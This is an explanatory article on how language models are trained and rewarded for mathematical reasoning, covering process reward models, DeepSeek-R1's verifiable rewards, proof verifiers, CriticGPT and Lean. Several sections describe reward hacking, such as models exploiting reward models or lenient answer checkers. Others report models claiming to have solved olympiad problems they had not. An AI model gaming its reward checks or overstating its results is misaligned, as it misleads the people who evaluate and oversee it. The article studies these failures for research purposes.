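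The rule suits short solutions, in which a mistake usually spoils everything after it. It suits recent reasoning models much less well, because they often notice a mistake and go back. Suppose the boat solution had continued after step 4 with "Wait, 0.2 litres is the amount per foot, so 80 feet gives 16 litres." The new step is correct, but a reward model trained only up to first errors has no training examples of a good step following a bad one. Multiplying the step scores adds to the problem, because if step 4 scores 0.1, the whole solution can't score more than 0.1, even if later steps correct the mistake. Step marking can therefore discourage backtracking, a fault that some researchers also find in comparisons between whole answers.

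In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) tested three public process reward models on solutions with correct final answers. Some solutions had no errors, and others contained errors that the model that wrote the solution had corrected. The table shows how often each reward model judged the solutions correct.

| Reward model | No errors | Corrected errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
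| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

Their remedy is to keep labelling steps after the first error. A step that builds on an earlier mistake counts as wrong, and a step that corrects the mistake or starts a sound new approach counts as correct. They had a reasoning model apply these rules and trained a new reward model on the labels. On their own test of individual steps, it scored 82.8, against 76.8 for the best of the other reward models. When choosing among 64 solutions to each MATH500 problem, it picked a correct one 81.6% of the time, against 77.8% for the next best. On AIME 2024, it only tied with the Math-Shepherd reward model, at eight problems out of 30.

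The step test may overstate how good the new reward model is, because the test's labels came partly from o1, a reasoning model of the kind that labelled the training data. The gain on MATH500 is more reliable, since it depends only on final answers.

Labels from continuations also become less reliable as solutions get longer. A model that can correct itself may recover from a wrong step, and that step is then marked as correct. When Yang and colleagues used two models to write the continuations, the labels agreed on only 79% of steps, and agreement was lower for longer solutions.

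### Expertise, cost and over-optimisation

Finding a wrong step takes more skill than choosing a preferred answer. Uesato and colleagues tested 91 candidates on four solutions to school-level problems, and only 21 marked at least three correctly. The researchers later discarded the training labels from four of those 21 because their marks disagreed too often with other people's.

For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues hired people with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics. Even they hesitated over olympiad problems when they weren't sure how to solve them, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Three experts marked each solution, and a fourth and fifth joined if needed until three agreed. The researchers still discarded about 30% of the solutions. The first three experts had all agreed on only 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions they kept.

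People therefore mark steps most reliably when they can already solve the problem, as with most arithmetic, or can look up the solution.

Marking each step takes a lot of labour. PRM800K covered 101,599 solutions before filtering. If labellers spent five minutes on each, the project would have taken nearly 8,500 hours. Automatic labelling can also take a lot of computation. Yang and colleagues used about 23,040 hours of A100 processor time to label roughly a million steps from continuations, and they found it faster to have a language model judge the steps directly.

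A reward model that chooses well among finished solutions may still be a poor training target, because the model being trained can learn to exploit the reward model's flaws without reasoning any better. *VeriGate* warns of this problem, known as reward hacking, and DeepSeek gave it as one reason for not using process reward models in R1.

This could happen, for example, when a solution's score is the product of its step scores. If every step scores 0.98, a 20-step solution scores 0.67 and a 10-step solution scores 0.82. A model could therefore raise its score by combining two steps into one, which would make its solutions harder for people to check.

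Over-optimisation is a risk, but it doesn't always happen. Wang and colleagues trained a model on step scores, with the usual penalty for moving far from the starting model, and it got more answers right. In Lightman and colleagues' tests on the easiest problems, the outcome reward model's choices got slightly worse as the number of solutions grew, because it scored some wrong solutions too highly. The process reward model's choices did not get worse. A wrong final answer is less likely to get past an answer key, but the key would give the boat solution full marks.

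## Rewarding answers that a program can check: DeepSeek-R1

A program can compare millions of final answers with an answer key using very little compute, although this doesn't check whether the reasoning in a solution is sound. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts each problem many times, and training makes the attempts that the program marks correct more likely.

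The best-known example is R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 and described in *Nature* that September. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, readers' preferences are an imperfect target for reinforcement learning because they are subjective, whereas a program can verify answers to maths and programming problems. Gibney (2025) reported in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that other researchers were already applying R1's methods to existing models and to other fields.

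### What the program rewards

DeepSeek first built R1-Zero, which it trained by reinforcement learning alone, starting from a base model with 671 billion parameters. Developers usually tune a base model on worked solutions first. DeepSeek skipped this step because, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains, the solutions that people write often leave out the checking and second thoughts that a model may need. R1-Zero could earn two rewards, which had equal weight:

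- **An accuracy reward** for a correct final answer. In maths, the model put its answer in a marked box, and a program compared it with the known answer. In programming, the software ran the model's code on a set of tests.
- **A format reward** for writing the reasoning between two agreed markers, separate from the answer.

Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning. R1's training problems included 26,000 in mathematics, each with a number, an expression or an equation as its answer. DeepSeek left out proofs because it is hard to determine whether they are correct.

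DeepSeek also chose not to use learned reward models on reasoning tasks. It had found that the model being trained learns to exploit them during large-scale training, and retraining the reward models takes computing power and complicates the process. Process reward models also require defining a step and judging whether it is correct, which are both hard in general reasoning. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling doesn't scale. DeepSeek did find that a language model could reliably mark short answers when given the correct answer for comparison.

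A small experiment shows how a more detailed reward can go wrong. In *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid*, Sahoo (2025) trained the small model Qwen3-4B on GSM8K problems with either a right-or-wrong reward or a graded one, which gave credit for numerically close answers, fluent text, and features such as length and mathematical symbols. The model solved 40 of 100 test problems after training with the right-or-wrong reward and 28 with the graded one. With so few problems and one training run each, some of the gap could be chance, but the graded formula is obviously flawed because it would give an answer of 398 to 17 × 24 more than 97% of the marks for correctness.

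### Learning from a group of attempts

R1-Zero learned through an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Each training step works like this:

1. The model writes 16 answers to each of 32 questions.
2. A program gives each answer its reward.
3. The algorithm calculates each answer's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the other answers to the same question.
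4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

The formula for the advantage is

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

Suppose a model writes eight answers to 17 × 24, and two are right. Without the format reward, the rewards are two 1s and six 0s. Their average is 0.25 and their standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. The table gives the advantages for other groups of eight.

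| Right answers | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to penalise |

Training reinforces a right answer more strongly when it is rare in its group. But if every answer in the group is wrong, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that question. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about a 15% chance of getting at least one right answer in a group of 16. If it solves the problem 0.1% of the time, the chance is about 1.6%. R1-Zero went through its training questions only about 1.6 times, so it may never have had a right answer to learn from on the hardest ones.

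An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second model to predict how an unfinished answer will turn out. This takes a lot of memory, and the prediction is hard to make when a model may later revise what it has written. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. Like the RLHF objective in the first section, GRPO includes a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model, but DeepSeek set the penalty's weight, β, at only 0.001. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 steps. Over 10,400 steps, the model could therefore move a long way from its starting point.

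### From R1-Zero to R1

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. On the hardest of MATH's five difficulty levels, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. R1 could not use a calculator or other tools, so its gains came from its own working.

R1-Zero's answers also became much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common, although nobody had given it examples of checking its work. A judge comparing two correct answers may penalise such backtracking, as Gemini did in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, but a program that checks only the final answer does not.

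Some of the test problems might have appeared in the base model's pretraining data. DeepSeek removed about six million maths texts that overlapped with test questions, but it acknowledges that its method would miss paraphrases. AIME 2025 is a better test because its problems came out after R1's training. R1 solved 75% of them.

R1-Zero was hard to read, sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and did less well at writing and general questions. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in four stages:

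1. It tuned the base model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. It applied RLVR, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. It tuned the base model again, this time on about 600,000 reasoning answers, which it had filtered for correctness, and 200,000 examples of other tasks.
4. It ran more reinforcement learning, with rule-based rewards for reasoning and learned reward models for helpfulness and safety.

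The table compares accuracy on AIME 2024 with scores on AlpacaEval, which tests chat answers.

| Version | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 24.7 |
| R1 after stage 1 | 59.0 | 50.1 |
| R1 after stage 2 | 74.0 | 55.8 |
| R1 after stage 3 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 after stage 4 | 79.8 | 87.6 |

RLVR in stage 2 added 15 points on AIME and less than six on AlpacaEval. Stage 4 added less than two points on AIME and more than 25 on AlpacaEval. The extra stages did not improve every maths score. On a 2024 Chinese maths olympiad, R1-Zero scored 88.1% and the finished R1 scored 78.8%.

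DeepSeek therefore used RLVR alongside preference training. For helpfulness, it trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers to questions that didn't require reasoning. An earlier DeepSeek model, V3, judged these pairs instead of people. It compared each pair four times, and DeepSeek kept those with a clear winner. The company used preference rewards only in the last 400 of stage 4's 1,700 steps, because training with them for longer led to reward hacking. The reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming contest problems.

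DeepSeek also had people and a language model rewrite examples so that R1 would present its reasoning in a conversational first person, because users tend to find this more engaging. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, which is the same risk that an assertive tone poses for raters.

### New ability or more reliable use of old ability

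A model that goes from 15.6% to 77.9% may have learned to solve new problems, or it may more reliably solve problems it could already solve occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to distinguish these explanations by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model gets right at least once in k attempts, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

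A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Pass@256 is therefore a rough measure of which problems the model can solve at all.

Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH and tested it on other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500. The table shows the results.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
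|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Accuracy on a single attempt rose sharply, but by the end of training the model solved fewer problems than the base model when both had 256 attempts. In a separate comparison on AIME 2024, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and a version trained with RLVR solved 19 of those 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve, and that the base model limits what the trained model can learn. By contrast, training a model to imitate a stronger model's reasoning widened the range of problems it could solve.

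The evidence that training narrows the range of problems a model can solve is weaker than the evidence that it makes the model more reliable. When the researchers compared six training algorithms, all six slightly raised pass@256 on MATH500, and three slightly raised it on the Omni-MATH test problems. The clearest decline came with longer training. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that overtraining lowers pass@256 even while a model is learning to solve new problems. It tracked individual problems and found that the model became able to solve some but lost the ability to solve others, with the losses increasingly offsetting the gains. Training only on problems the model failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's.

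That last result is consistent with GRPO's inability to learn from a group of failures. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time fails eight times in a row about 66% of the time, so a model that fails eight times may still be able to solve the problem. Practice on easier problems can also help.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two views. Like a long sum with many carries, a long solution succeeds only if every step does, so small improvements in each step can greatly improve the whole. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 70% of the time. Its chance of getting all 20 right is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08%, so it will probably fail in all 256 attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the chance becomes 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The model can now solve a problem it would almost never have solved before, without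 having learned any new kind of step.

How much a model gains from reinforcement learning depends on its ability before training. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a consensus that reinforcement learning mainly improves reliability on tasks where the base model already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour on tasks at the edge of its ability. In DeepSeek's early experiments, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters did not meaningfully improve on AIME. Larger models improved substantially. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025), RLVR reduced calculation errors in models that could already reason about the problems well enough, but models with 3 billion parameters failed to reason before and after training.

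*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RLVR changed models' final outputs without reshaping their internal representations of arithmetic errors. This supports the view that training draws out existing ability rather than adding new ability, although a person who needs one correct total benefits either way.

When training leaves a model unable to solve a problem it used to solve, the loss matters more to someone who can run the model many times on each problem. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that repeated attempts are most useful on problems that a model solves only occasionally. If training removes those rare successes, a checker will find no right answer among the attempts, even though average accuracy has improved.

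### Gains from random rewards

Some models get better at maths even when the reward doesn't depend on correctness. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in RLVR, describes an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewarding correct answers. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025.

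A coin toss favours no answer, so one would expect its effects to cancel out. Researchers have proposed three explanations for why they might not:

- GRPO limits how far one update can change an answer's probability. This limit, called clipping, may favour habits that the model already has, such as Qwen's tendency to reason in the style of computer code.
- Qwen may have seen the test problems during pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark without this problem, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
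- Stronger models may benefit whatever their family. One study found gains outside the Qwen family and calculated that the effect of clipping was too small to explain them.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that random rewards with clipping mainly affect how varied a model's answers are. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that the effect of random rewards also depends on the prompt. Training an OLMo 2 model with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens gave sharply different results with and without an instruction to solve a maths problem. Qwen and Llama models showed the same pattern.

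These studies show that a Qwen model's gain on an old benchmark is poor evidence that the model learned from being told which answers were right, but they don't show that correct rewards are useless. A convincing experiment needs newer problems, several model families and a control group with random rewards. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* included such a control group, and random rewards barely helped.

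### What an answer check misses

One of the solutions that Yue and colleagues publish as correct contains two mistakes in addition. The AIME problem concerns a town of 900 residents, all of whom own candy hearts. Of these residents, 195 also own a diamond ring, 367 own golf clubs and 562 own a garden spade. Exactly two of the four things belong to 437 residents, and exactly three belong to 234. The question is how many residents own all four. After several false starts, the model reached a valid equation, in which X is the answer:

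900 = (195 + 367 + 562 + 900) − 437 − 2 × 234 − 3X

The numbers in brackets add up to 2,024, but the model wrote 1,924. The next two amounts, 437 and 468, add up to 905, but the model wrote 805. Both totals are 100 too low, so the errors cancel out and the model gets the right answer, 73. RLVR would give this solution the full accuracy reward and make both errors slightly more likely.

The example also suggests that the researchers' checks were a little generous. They read solutions to the GSM8K problems that each model solved less than 5% of the time, and judged that the base model had reached 24 of 25 answers by sound reasoning at least once. Such checks matter because a model given many attempts can guess the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Programming tests are much harder to pass by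 luck, and Yue and colleagues found similar results on them.

Guessing can also affect training. R1's training set included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options. A random guess earns the accuracy reward 12.5% to 25% of the time, and a lucky guess gets the same advantage as a well-reasoned answer.

It's unclear how well this kind of training teaches a model to recover from its mistakes. R1-Zero often rechecked its work, but Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, saw no such benefit in a much smaller experiment. They asked Qwen3-4B to continue 100 solutions that each began with a planted error. It reached the right answer in 20% of cases before training, 19% after ordinary training on final answers, and 24% when the training also included planted errors. Each figure has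 a standard error of about four points, so these differences may be due to chance.

The program that checks the answers can make mistakes. If the answer key gives ½ and the program compares only text, it will reject 0.5. Random mistakes do limited damage. If a program accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers falls from 1 to 0.8, but right answers still earn more.

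Consistent marking mistakes are more dangerous because a model can learn to exploit them. The generous rule Bie and colleagues used to mark sums did little harm in a test, but as a training reward it would encourage a model to list several possible totals. DeepSeek's rule that the final answer must appear in a box makes this harder.

A model can exploit such a flaw only after coming across it. According to *Checking the Checkers*, weaker models may never do so, and Llama 3.1 8B resisted reward hacking under conditions where Qwen models of similar size did not. A checker that seems safe with one model may therefore fail with a more capable one.

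### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else favors guessing over answering "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns an average reward of p, while "I don't know" always earns 0, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right does better on average. In the group of eight above, "I don't know" would get the same advantage as a wrong answer, −0.58. ReTool's reward of −1 for wrong answers has the same effect, because "I don't know" also fails to match the answer key and gets −1.

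Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose telling models in advance how much a mistake will cost. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence a model should have before it answers. If t is 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, and a model with probability p of being right can expect

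p − 3(1 − p)

This is positive only when p is above 75%. The table compares the two ways of marking.

| Chance of being right | Average mark, 1 or 0 | Average mark, with the penalty | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | −2.6 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |

Kalai and colleagues intend this mainly as a reform of benchmarks.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) changed the training reward. Their models give an answer and state their confidence in it, q, between 0 and 1. The reward is a correctness score, 1 for right or 0 for wrong, minus the square of the difference between q and that score. At 60% confidence, a right answer earns 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 and a wrong answer earns 0 − 0.6² = −0.36.

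If the true chance of being right is p, the average reward is highest when q equals p, and that highest value is p². A model that is right 60% of the time receives an average reward of 0.36 if it states 60% confidence, but only 0.2 if it claims to be certain. Since p² rises with p, the model still receives more reward for being right more often. Damani and colleagues found that ordinary RLVR made calibration worse, while their reward improved it without reducing accuracy.

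### How much later models owe to RLVR

R1's results are now well behind the frontier. The larger Olmo 3 model, with only 32 billion parameters, slightly beat R1's score on AIME 2025. The best models of late 2026 are much stronger at mathematics than either, though Mohsenvand found that they still get some very long sums wrong.

It's hard to say how much of this progress came from RLVR. The Olmo 3 paper reports scores after each stage of training, but the companies behind the leading models don't disclose how much RLVR contributes to their models' mathematical ability. Better pretraining, imitation of stronger models and longer reasoning could each explain part of the improvement.

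## Proofs, which have no final answer to check

Graders can't mark a proof with an answer key, because the problem already states the conclusion. In Problem 1 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), for example, contestants had to prove that for any positive whole numbers k and d, every digit of nᵏ in base 2n is greater than d whenever n is odd and large enough. Correct and incorrect attempts end with the same claim, so a program that checked only the ending would pass them all.

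The argument is short when k = 2. If n is odd, n² equals (n − 1)/2 × 2n + n, so its digits in base 2n are (n − 1)/2 and n. Both exceed d once n is greater than 2d + 1. But checking k = 2 and k = 3 and then stating that the pattern continues proves nothing about k = 4. Someone has to read the whole argument to notice the gap, which is why DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training.

### Expert marks for the 2025 olympiad

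In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had 11 reasoning models attempt the six USAMO problems four times each. The four judges had each been on a national team for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the final stage of selection for one. Two judges marked each solution out of 7, with partial credit, so the maximum total for the six problems was 42.

The researchers also tried language models as graders, giving them the marking scheme and a correct solution. The table shows average totals for six of the 11 models.

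| Model that wrote the proofs | Expert judges | o4-mini as grader | o3-mini as grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 12.6 | 12.0 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 13.8 | 19.6 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 13.2 | 20.4 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 15.9 | 21.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, original version | 2.0 | 6.4 | 19.3 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 11.1 | 19.5 |

The original R1 got less than 5% of the marks, although it had solved about 80% of the problems in AIME 2024, a qualifying competition for the USAMO. The top four models earned most of their points on the two easiest problems. Their scores may be slightly too high, because the judges marked them later and could partly tell which model had written each solution. Three of the four models were released after the problems became public.

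The models' most common faults were logical, such as an unjustified step or a crucial claim dismissed as "trivial". The models also often assumed that a pattern in small cases would hold for all numbers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro cited theorems that the judges couldn't find. The models generally calculated well without tools, and the May version of R1 made no critical calculation errors.

Some errors looked like effects of training on final answers. One problem required finding all values of k with a certain property. The model QwQ correctly worked out that every even number has the property, but then boxed only the number 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame training that rewards a boxed answer, which is plausible, though they didn't test it.

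Human contestants usually know when they haven't solved a problem. The models almost always wrote that they had solved it. The notable exceptions were two attempts in which o3 wrote that it had no rigorous solution.

The model graders scored proofs too high. o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5 points, while the experts gave them 0.9. o4-mini's scores were closer to the experts' overall, but of the 11 models graded, it overrated OpenAI's by about 8 points on average and the others by about 3. A developer who had used either grader as a reward in training would have rewarded many unsound proofs presented as sound.

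### Gold medals four months later

In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Asher (2025) noted on a forum for users of the proof-checking software Lean that OpenAI's model used no tools and had about as much time as the contestants, though it was unclear how much computing power it used. The model gave no answer to the sixth problem, and members of the OpenAI team discussed in an interview with Scientific American why this was a step towards solving hallucination.

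These results show that the USAMO scores did not reflect a lasting limit. The systems were unreleased, however, so the results don't mean that public models had improved that much between March and July.

Research problems are harder to mark. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents a model's attempts at ten problems set by leading experts, some of which had been open for years before those experts solved them. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, OpenAI judged after expert feedback that at least five attempts were probably correct. Another attempt, which OpenAI had been confident about, turned out to be wrong. Researchers sometimes prompted the model as it worked, so it did not work entirely alone.

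### Training a model to mark proofs

If a model could mark proofs reliably, its marks could serve as a reward. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe how DeepSeek trained one:

1. The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems that call for proofs, and an earlier DeepSeek model wrote attempts.
2. Mathematical experts scored a sample of the attempts. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound one with minor errors or omissions scored 0.5, and a fatally flawed one scored 0.
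3. The researchers trained a verifier to read a proof, list its faults and predict the expert's score. Its reward was 1 minus the gap between the two scores.
4. Experts scored the quality of the verifier's criticisms, and the researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those scores.
5. They trained the verifier again, multiplying its reward by the meta-verifier's score.
6. They trained a proof-writing model, the generator, with the verifier's score as its reward.

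Without the meta-verifier, a verifier that correctly gave a bad proof 0 would earn full marks in step 3 even if the fault it reported did not exist. With the meta-verifier, the average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted scores were as accurate as before. The meta-verifier itself measured this improvement, so the actual gain may be smaller.

Grading proofs therefore brings back human judgement, but experts mark each proof against a written standard instead of choosing the one they prefer. A rater who has to choose between two invalid proofs rewards one of them, whereas an expert using this scale gives both 0, even if one reads well.

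The generator also had to mark its own work. It wrote a proof, criticised it and gave it a score, and its reward was

0.76 × verifier's score + 0.24 × self-assessment

The self-assessment is 1 minus the gap between the generator's score for itself and the verifier's score, multiplied by the meta-verifier's score for the criticism. If the meta-verifier gives the criticism full marks, the rewards are:

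| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A generator that fails to prove a theorem gets some reward for reporting the failure, whereas R1's accuracy reward gave nothing for doing so. But the incentive is crude. If a proof can only be perfect or worthless, and the generator estimates a 60% chance that it is perfect, the generator still maximizes its expected reward by rating the proof perfect.

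As the generator improved, its mistakes became subtler and experts took longer to find them. In the last two rounds of training, DeepSeek stopped using human labels. The verifier read each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked its reports of errors. A proof received the lowest score supported by enough confirmed reports, or full marks if none was confirmed. Shao and colleagues write that these labels agreed well with expert judgement, but they give no figure.

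Having a verifier read a proof repeatedly helps only with faults that the verifier sometimes detects. If it has a 20% chance of detecting a fault on each reading, and the readings are independent, the chance that 64 readings all miss the fault is 0.8⁶⁴, or less than one in a million. If the chance of detection is 2%, all 64 readings miss the fault 27% of the time.

The finished model solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Experts marked the proofs. The model had far more attempts than any contestant. Its search for each solution began with 64 proofs, each read 64 times, which made 4,096 readings before the first revision.

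DeepSeek also reports that the model outscored GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a set of 91 in-house problems. This is weaker evidence, because the model had been trained to score well with the same verifier that did the grading.

### Critics that help people check

Model-written criticism can also go to a human reader, who decides whether to believe it. OpenAI tested this on code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024), training CriticGPT to quote the parts of an answer that looked wrong and explain the problem.

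The researchers trained the critic with RLHF but, unusually, the contractors who rated its critiques already knew about at least one bug in the code. The contractors had inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and recorded their changes, so when they compared several critiques of that code, they could tell whether a critique had found something real. When the researchers left out the inserted bugs, raters agreed with each other less often and the resulting critics were much worse. Preference feedback on technical work evidently improves when raters know part of the answer.

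CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each example. For mistakes ChatGPT had made on its own, raters preferred the model-written critique to the human one 63% of the time.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist much more often than people did. Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but also contained more invented ones. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments found about as many problems as CriticGPT alone and raised fewer false alarms, though still more than people working without it.

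False alarms matter most when real errors are rare. Suppose that 10% of proofs contain a mistake, and that a critic flags 80% of the flawed proofs and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 proofs, it will flag 80 flawed ones and 180 sound ones, so more than two-thirds of its flags will be wrong. Readers who trust the critic will reject sound proofs, and if they learn to distrust it, they may accept a flawed one.

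OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on mostly non-code ChatGPT training data that a rater had marked as flawless. When people reviewed answers the critic had objected to, along with its critiques, they found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second rater lowered the rating of flawless-rated answers by a similar amount only 6% of the time. The two groups may not be comparable, because the first included only answers the critic had objected to. Even so, the result shows that ordinary raters had approved many answers with serious faults.

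McAleese and colleagues did not test whether training on the assisted ratings produces a better model. They warn that critics may introduce consistent biases of their own, which could make the training worse.

### How well models locate a mistake

Evidence from 2025 on how well models find errors is mixed. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) gave models incorrect solutions to maths problems and asked them to find the first wrong step. The table shows how often three of the models identified that step.

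| Model | School problems, no help | School problems, with correct solution | Competition problems, no help | Competition problems, with correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49.9% | 62.4% | 24.1% | 39.5% |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 63.6% | 39.3% | 43.7% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 54.9% | 64.1% | 42.5% | 49.7% |

Choosing a step at random would have succeeded 18.3% of the time on the school problems and 9.5% on the competition problems. A model's ability to solve a problem was a poor predictor of whether it could find the mistake in someone else's attempt. When asked to rewrite a student's solution, Qwen2.5-72B-Math often failed to correct the first error and then made further mistakes, apparently to reach the answer it had been shown.

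These are 2024 models that don't reason at length, so the paper's title is now overstated. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, was far better at finding the first error in a solution on the ProcessBench test.

Long documents are harder to check. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used language models to insert errors into published machine-learning papers. Each error undermined one of the paper's main claims. GPT-5 did best of the five models tested. Its list of suspicious passages included the inserted error 39.1% of the time when it could name ten passages, and 19.2% when it could name three. These papers are not mathematical proofs, and they may contain other mistakes for a model to find. But a reader who relied on such a list would still miss most of the inserted errors.

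### What Lean guarantees

A proof assistant removes the need for judgement about the individual steps. Lean, the best known in this field, is a programming language in which people or models write mathematical statements and proofs. A small program at its core, called the kernel, checks that every step follows from the rules of logic, the definitions and results already proved. Here are two complete examples, where "rfl" tells Lean to work out both sides and confirm that they match:

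```
example : 17 * 24 = 408 := rfl
example : 2 - 5 + 5 = 5 := rfl
```

Lean accepts the first line and would reject it if 398 replaced 408. A confident tone or a long argument doesn't make it more likely to accept an error. If the kernel works correctly, anything it accepts follows from the stated assumptions.

Lean also accepts the second line, which looks false. By default it treats these numbers as natural numbers, which have no negatives, so 2 − 5 gives 0 and adding 5 gives 5. The proof is valid, but someone who meant ordinary subtraction has proved the wrong thing. Similar mistakes can go unnoticed in research mathematics. A definition may differ slightly from the usual one, or the assumptions may contradict each other, in which case any conclusion follows from them. Lean can't detect that a formal statement fails to express what its author meant, so a person has to compare the statement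 with the original problem.

A reader must also check that the proof is complete. Lean lets authors write "sorry" in place of a missing step and fill it in later. When OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs in August 2026, Quartz (2026) reported that the proofs contained no "sorry". The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, cautioned that the Lean proofs did not establish that all ten results proved what they claimed, though he thought the signs were good.

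Checking a formal statement is usually much less work than checking a proof, because the statement and its definitions are much shorter. This makes Lean attractive for testing models on open problems, which have no answer key. *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, accepts only a Lean proof of a conjecture or of its negation.

Lean can supply an automatic reward for proofs, as an answer key does for sums. Systems that write formal proofs have done well at olympiads. According to Shao and colleagues, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 IMO after intensive computation, and ByteDance's Seed-Prover solved five of the six problems in 2025.

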